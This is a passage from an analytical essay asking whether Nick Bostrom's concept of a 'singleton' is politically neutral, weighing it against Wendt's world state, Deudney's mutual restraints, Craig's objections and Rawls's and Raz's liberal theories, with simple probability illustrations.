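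Bostrom took no side on whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the host government might help it by letting it buy its rivals or by cutting them off from advanced chips. But even this monopolist would lack the powers of a singleton. The host government could stop it from releasing a product, and the shareholders could vote. Foreign governments might also hold keys to its data centres, so that two-thirds of them, for instance, could together shut the machines down if the host tried to seize the company.

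In a preamble to the LessWrong version of the paper, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said that his conviction in it was not very high. He intended it mainly for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he wrote, governance might need fundamental changes, and people might have superintelligent advisers to help them decide. The singleton hypothesis is about what happens eventually, so it mostly concerns the time after the period the model was meant for.

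## Whether the concept is neutral

In November 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians list that the singleton hypothesis was "silent" on what a singleton would be efficient for. In the 2005 note he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that the concept was much broader than that of a world government. He doesn't seem to have called the concept politically neutral. In the 2005 note "neutral" describes some possible singletons, presumably ones that are neither good nor bad on the whole, rather than the concept itself.

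Readers could still take these remarks to mean that the concept favours no side. There are four things they might mean by that:

- Neutrality about form: the concept doesn't favour any one way of organising the single agency.
- Neutrality about goals: a singleton can aim at anything.
- Neutrality about value: a singleton can be good or bad and still be a singleton.
- Neutrality about what to do: a person can accept the definition, and even the prediction, without being committed to building a singleton or to opposing one.

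A word can be neutral in one of these ways and not in another. "Cure" is neutral about form, because a cure can be a pill, an operation or a change of diet, but not about value, because nothing that leaves patients worse off is a cure.

An objection can also weaken an argument without showing a flaw in the definitions it uses. Economists define a monopoly by the number of sellers, and that definition is as useful to people who want to protect monopolies as to people who want to break them up. A bad argument that all monopolies are harmful doesn't show that the definition is flawed.

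### Why the concept looks neutral

Bostrom defined the singleton by what it does, much as people define a clock, a word that applies equally to sundials and wristwatches. He was interested in whether a species can solve global coordination problems, so it made sense to set aside how it solves them.

Bostrom also acknowledged the drawbacks. In his seven-page note, he gave the disadvantages about as much space as the advantages and allowed that people might be right to resist. In the 2004 chapter, he had called present policy "a separate question".

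The word is as useful to people who want to prevent any singleton as to people who want to build one, and sceptics have used it without difficulty. A LessWrong post on the risks and benefits of a singleton said that one would reduce most of the largest dangers, since the risk of nuclear war would fade and the world could plan for pandemics together. But it made an exception for a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024) called the concept flexible and doubted that everyone would agree on a singleton.

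### One agency, many, and the orders in between

The definition is nearly neutral among the forms on Bostrom's lists, but governments and machines fit it more easily than shared values or moral codes, which have no ruler and count as an "agency" only in a loose sense. This may be why readers tend to picture a government. The LessWrong post, for example, treats "a single world government" and "a singleton" as the same thing.

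The definition works less well for orders that aren't on the lists. Bostrom's case for a singleton compares it with a world of "a large number of independent agencies at the top level", but there are many possibilities between one and a large number. Suppose that each party to a disarmament treaty has a 99% chance of keeping it in any given year, whatever the others do. With two hundred parties, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is 13%. With three parties, it is 97%. So some of the problems that seem to come from having no singleton may come from having too many powers. Small numbers don't guarantee success, since the United States and the Soviet Union were only two powers and still had a nuclear arms race.

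Political scientists have described some of the orders in between. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) argued that the world will end up with a single authority over organised violence, and guessed that this will take less than a hundred years. He followed the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. Countries in his world state could keep their own cultures, economies, local politics and even armies, as long as some common procedure could command a response to threats. He thought the European Union was not far from meeting the requirements within its region.

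Wendt's world state and Bostrom's singleton overlap only partly. Wendt requires a state to be legitimate, meaning that its people accept its rule as right. A gang that terrorised the whole planet would be a singleton but not a world state, however secure it was. Conversely, a world state that left the economy to its members might be unable to levy the tax that Bostrom wanted to impose on fitness-maximizers, and would then not meet the 2005 definition. Bostrom's concept is therefore more neutral about form than Wendt's, though Wendt allowed that people have sometimes accepted monarchies, communist states and even dictatorships as legitimate.

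Wendt's theory also includes an order just short of a world state, which he called collective security. Every country treats an attack on one as an attack on all, but each keeps its sovereignty and helps the others by choice. He thought this could not last, because a member could leave and rearm, and people in weaker countries would have no enforceable right to protection. He expected that as weapons became more destructive and widespread, even the great powers would find it safer to accept a common authority than to refuse one.

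If Wendt is right, it matters little that Bostrom ignores the orders in between, because the world will pass through them. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, disputed that a world state is inevitable, objecting that very little apart from death is beyond human free will and social construction. Wendt's prediction is also very hard to refute, since he allowed for long reversals and said that his argument did not depend on his estimate of a hundred years.

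Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, treats the middle ground as a goal. He argues that states used to grow by conquering their neighbours or by uniting against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons have made rivals easier to destroy but harder to conquer, and there is no enemy outside the Earth. A world state is therefore unlikely to form by either route, but independent nuclear powers are too dangerous to leave as they are. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), an interview that covers his 2007 book *Bounding Power*, Deudney proposed that countries bind one another with increasingly authoritative restraints while they reduce and slow down their nuclear forces. He said this would take the world out of anarchy "but not toward hierarchy".

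One of his measures is a global agency that holds part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and releases them only under certain conditions. It could stop a launch, but it could not order one, collect taxes or move borders, so it would not be a singleton. Bostrom's definition puts a world with this agency in the same class as the world of 1914, although the difference between them might determine whether humanity survives.

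Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubts that Deudney's order could stay between anarchy and hierarchy. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and one secret arsenal could threaten everyone who had disarmed. The agency would need sweeping powers to search for weapons and to use force against cheats, which would make it the kind of hierarchy Deudney wanted to avoid. Without those powers, no nuclear state would trust it enough to disarm. Craig points out that in 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff did not think even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was good enough.

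Craig's main evidence is an American proposal of that year, the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international body would control atomic energy, and the UN Security Council could punish violators without any country having a veto. The United States would give up nothing until a full system of inspection was in place. Although the authority was formally international, only the United States could have staffed the inspections and supplied the troops, and Craig argues that Stalin correctly saw the plan as American supremacy. Craig thinks that who actually runs a world government matters more than how it is formally proposed.

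This is a good objection to anyone who argues that states should trust a particular singleton because the concept is neutral. A government that expects its rival to run an agency will take little comfort in the agency counting as a democratic republic. Bostrom didn't make that mistake, however. His definition leaves open who is in charge, and the Soviets objected to a particular answer to that question.

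Treaties on single hazards are even more modest. Deudney mentions the Outer Space Treaty and the Law of the Sea. Both superpowers supported them during the Cold War, but he thinks they are now decaying.

| Order | What countries share | What they keep | A singleton in the 2005 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendt's world state | Authority over organised violence | Culture, economy and local politics | Only if it can also control matters such as taxation and territory |
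| Wendt's collective security | A commitment to defend one another | Sovereignty, including the option of leaving | No |
| Deudney's mutual restraints | Control over the most dangerous weapons | Most other powers | No |
| A treaty on one hazard | Rules about that hazard | Everything else | No |

Bostrom's definition isn't faulty for excluding three of these orders, since any definition has to exclude something. His claim that only a singleton could control evolution is easier to challenge, because it holds only if none of the three could do so. Bostrom argued that independent powers would fail to control evolution if they competed freely, but he didn't argue this for powers that had restrained one another.

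Even if the concept is neutral about the form a singleton takes, some forms may be more likely than others. Deudney thinks that large-scale expansion into space would probably produce a very hierarchical government on Earth. He argues that a state that controlled the space around the planet could fire down on everyone else, and that huge projects in orbit would have military uses even if their builders meant them to be peaceful. If independent colonies developed elsewhere, Earth would have to unite and arm itself against them. Bostrom wanted the singleton to come before the colonies, which would avoid the last of these pressures, but the first two would arise near Earth.

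### Goals

The definition is neutral about goals. A singleton could devote itself to music, making paper clips or the wishes of a single family. Even the "global efficiency" of the 1998 post could serve any of these goals.

The definition doesn't require a singleton to try to stay in power, but the singletons that last will tend to be those that do. A world government whose only goal is to disarm everybody and then hand power back to the old states is a singleton while it lasts. Suppose there are a thousand singletons on distant planets, and that half of them have a 1% chance of giving up power each century, while the other half never would. After fifty thousand years, about three of the first five hundred would remain, along with all of the others, so nearly all the surviving singletons would be determined to stay in power.

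The 2005 hypothesis, that a singleton will form at some time, implies nothing about the singleton's goals. The 1998 thesis, that a *permanent* singleton will form, implies a little about them, since a permanent singleton must either want to continue or be unable to stop. This doesn't show that such a singleton would be oppressive, because a kind government may also want to continue. But it does mean that the singletons that last will be those with one of these traits, a selection effect similar to the one Bostrom feared competition would have on the rest of us.

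### Does the definition contain a benefit?

Bostrom chose the ability to solve global coordination problems as the essential property of singletons. This sounds like praise, because solving a coordination problem gives everyone involved an outcome they prefer. A critic might say that Bostrom built usefulness into the definition and then presented it as a finding.

Supremacy, the other main element in the definition, doesn't sound as pleasant, and either element can exist without the other. A world emperor may be impossible to overthrow but unable to organise a vaccination campaign because his officials lie to him. A respected treaty office may be able to settle every dispute that countries bring to it, even though those countries could abolish it at any time.

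They can also work against each other. Suppose nearly everyone on Earth wants to be rid of a tyrant, but anyone who rebels alone will die. The tyrant's subjects have a coordination problem, and he stays in power by preventing them from solving it. A regime that uses its supremacy in this way deliberately keeps one of the most important global problems unsolved.

The meaning of "solve" also matters. Suppose two countries in an arms race each have a standard of living of 2, and would each have 3 if both disarmed. A conqueror ends the race by confiscating their weapons, but leaves each country with 1, so both are worse off than they were during the race. If solving the problem means reaching a result that the parties prefer, the conqueror hasn't solved it. If it means only ending the race, he has, but then the ability to solve coordination problems is not much of a recommendation.

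Bostrom has a good reply. His definition refers to an *ability*, so it doesn't imply that singletons are good. The conqueror could have given both countries 3, and the tyrant could resign. Similarly, a surgeon's skill is useful for both healing and torture, and the first use doesn't make "surgeon" a biased word.

The objection does have some force against Bostrom's description of singletons. He could have chosen another property they share, such as the fact that nobody can escape or remove them. "A world order from which there is no exit" would pick out much the same governments and machines, but few readers would expect a list of advantages to follow. Although the concept is neutral about value, Bostrom's choice of "essential property" leans slightly in favour of singletons.

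### The good type and the type people get

The bias is easier to see in Bostrom's comparison of advantages and disadvantages. He gave a reason for favouring a singleton "of a good type". The main risk was that a singleton would turn out to be of a bad type. However, people who try to build a good singleton may end up with a different type.

Let a divided world have a value of 0, a good singleton a value of G and a bad one a value of −B. If an attempt produces a good singleton with probability p and a bad one otherwise, it is worth making only if

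p × G > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (G + B)

If a bad singleton would be as bad as a good one would be good, the attempt needs a better than even chance of success. If a bad one would be four times as bad as a good one would be good, the attempt needs more than an 80% chance. A divided world may also be heading for disaster, in which case its value is below 0 and the required chance is lower. Bostrom gave no value for p, the chance of success, and the list of problems that a good singleton could solve doesn't help estimate it.

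He did suggest that a good singleton could make itself safer by keeping a variety of societies inside it. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggested that a world government could hold regular elections, as Western governments do, so that competition would continue in a form less likely to cause serious damage. Another commenter was more doubtful, because parties might go on competing for office while competition between political systems slowed down. This commenter questioned whether a world democracy would let anyone try futarchy, Hanson's proposal that betting markets should choose policies. Today a single country could try it while the others watched.

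This objection weakens the case for favouring a singleton but does not affect the definition, because a singleton that turns out badly is still a singleton. Bostrom might answer that he was only listing reasons on each side. That is true, but the reasons he listed in favour apply to a kind of singleton that people would get only through luck or care.

### Whose idea of a good life?

The erosion argument depends on a view about value more than any other part of Bostrom's case. In the 2004 chapter he called the policy of favouring eudaemonic agents "affirmative action for eudaemonic activities". Beyond taxes and subsidies, he suggested that a singleton could restrict what non-eudaemonic entities may own and ban the creation of agents with psychopathic tendencies or values unfriendly to humans.

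Liberal philosophers disagree about whether a state may act on such a view. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that citizens have different ideas of a good life, and that a just state should not impose one of them. On his principles, a government may not subsidise opera merely because opera is intrinsically valuable, if the cost falls on people who get nothing from it. Those who want opera can agree to tax themselves. Joseph Raz replied in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments may, and should, help people to lead worthwhile lives. He thought that freedom matters because it lets people choose among good options, and that good options often need public support to survive. A government can subsidise some activities without forbidding the rest.

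Bostrom's policy looks like Raz's on a larger scale. A subsidy for art, friendship and play, funded by those who only work and multiply, is close to Rawls's opera example. Rawls later allowed ordinary legislation more freedom to support such things, but he kept the strict rule for constitutional essentials. Bostrom wanted his singleton to protect eudaemonic agents permanently, so that protection would be hard to treat as ordinary legislation.

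Rawls might have found Bostrom's argument about free riding easier to accept. If everyone wants eudaemonic agents to survive but leaves the cost to others, a tax to preserve them is like a tax for a flood wall, and the state does not have to judge whether people are right to want it. The difficulty is that under Bostrom's proposal much of the money comes from outsourcers and fitness-maximizers, who did not ask for this protection and may not benefit from it.

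Whether anybody is wronged depends on who the maximizers are. The mindless outsourcers in the scenario end up with no experiences and no idea of a good life, so there is nobody to treat unfairly. This is harder to say of conscious people who love their work or want as many descendants as possible. The Hutterites, for example, regard high fertility as a sign of divine blessing. If a singleton taxed fast reproduction, it would tax them for a religious conviction, and judging their way of life less worthwhile than dancing would not make the tax neutral.

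Leaving the laws unchanged wouldn't be neutral in its effects either. Laws already help determine which types multiply, and the existing ones would in practice favour the maximizers. Rawls could answer that he asked the state to be neutral in its reasons, not its effects, since no set of laws affects every way of life equally. But that answer may do little to console people whose way of life disappears under even-handed laws.

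These points concern Bostrom's argument for a singleton, not the definition, since a singleton devoted only to economic output would still be a singleton. The argument also doesn't depend on Bostrom's preferences. The reasoning is the same if "eudaemonic" is replaced with any trait that slows growth, such as keeping the Sabbath, refusing to eat meat or fighting duels. Competition gradually eliminates the trait, so people who want to keep it forever have a reason to want a singleton that protects it. In that general form the argument is neutral among values. But people with incompatible values would each have a reason to want a different singleton, and the argument gives them no reason to want one that somebody else controls.

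### What to do

Bostrom was least neutral when he gave practical advice. In the 2002 paper he recommended four kinds of technology because they could reduce many dangers at once: superintelligence, the enhancement of human intelligence, information technology, and surveillance. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing them "as vigorously as possible". He also thought that an integrated system of international security and the traditions that help democracies prosper were worth cultivating.

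He discussed force through an example in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler. Designs for dangerous self-copying robots are already on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. Bostrom concluded that the only option was to stop the technology from spreading until defences were ready. Countries could allow assemblers but would have to limit their use for a time and accept thorough monitoring.

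Bostrom justified force against a state that refused by calling the refusal itself an act of aggression, since it would put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted people to think this through in advance because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger demonstrated, and in this case the demonstration might kill everyone.

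In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that technologies that help attackers and defenders equally are "neutral" for security unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case they are an advantage to the extent that they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Whether or not the concept of a singleton is neutral, this advice favors one group of countries, and a strategist in Moscow or Beijing could have written the same sentence about a different group.

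Bostrom knew that dictators could misuse surveillance, and in a footnote compared it to a hammer, which can crush skulls. His answer was the two-way transparency advocated by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. That would make abuse harder to hide, but if a singleton can defeat every internal threat, citizens might see an injustice and be unable to stop it.

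The advice on surveillance also affects whether a singleton forms. Bostrom thought that surveillance could make one easier to create and harder to overthrow. If better surveillance raised the chance of a singleton from 30% to 50%, and 40% of singletons were bad, the chance of a bad one would rise from 12% to 20%. Anyone who follows the advice is therefore taking a position on singletons, even if they don't intend to.

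Bostrom was never neutral about what to do, but the concept is, because none of these recommendations follows from its definition. The word "singleton" appears only in the appendix of the 2002 paper, and he based his case for using force on the threat of self-copying weapons. A person could accept the concept and still campaign against surveillance, or support a preemptive strike and still hope that no singleton ever forms.

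The erosion argument comes closer to a recommendation when it is combined with Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb in the same paper that we should maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. If erosion would be such a disaster and only a singleton could prevent it, a follower of Maxipok can't be indifferent to singletons. But whether the rule favours building one depends on the probabilities. If there were a 20% chance of erosion without a singleton and a 15% chance that a singleton would become a permanent tyranny, the rule would favour building one, other risks being equal. If the chance of tyranny were 25%, it would favour staying divided. Bostrom was right to call present policy a separate question, because the argument for a singleton doesn't include either probability.
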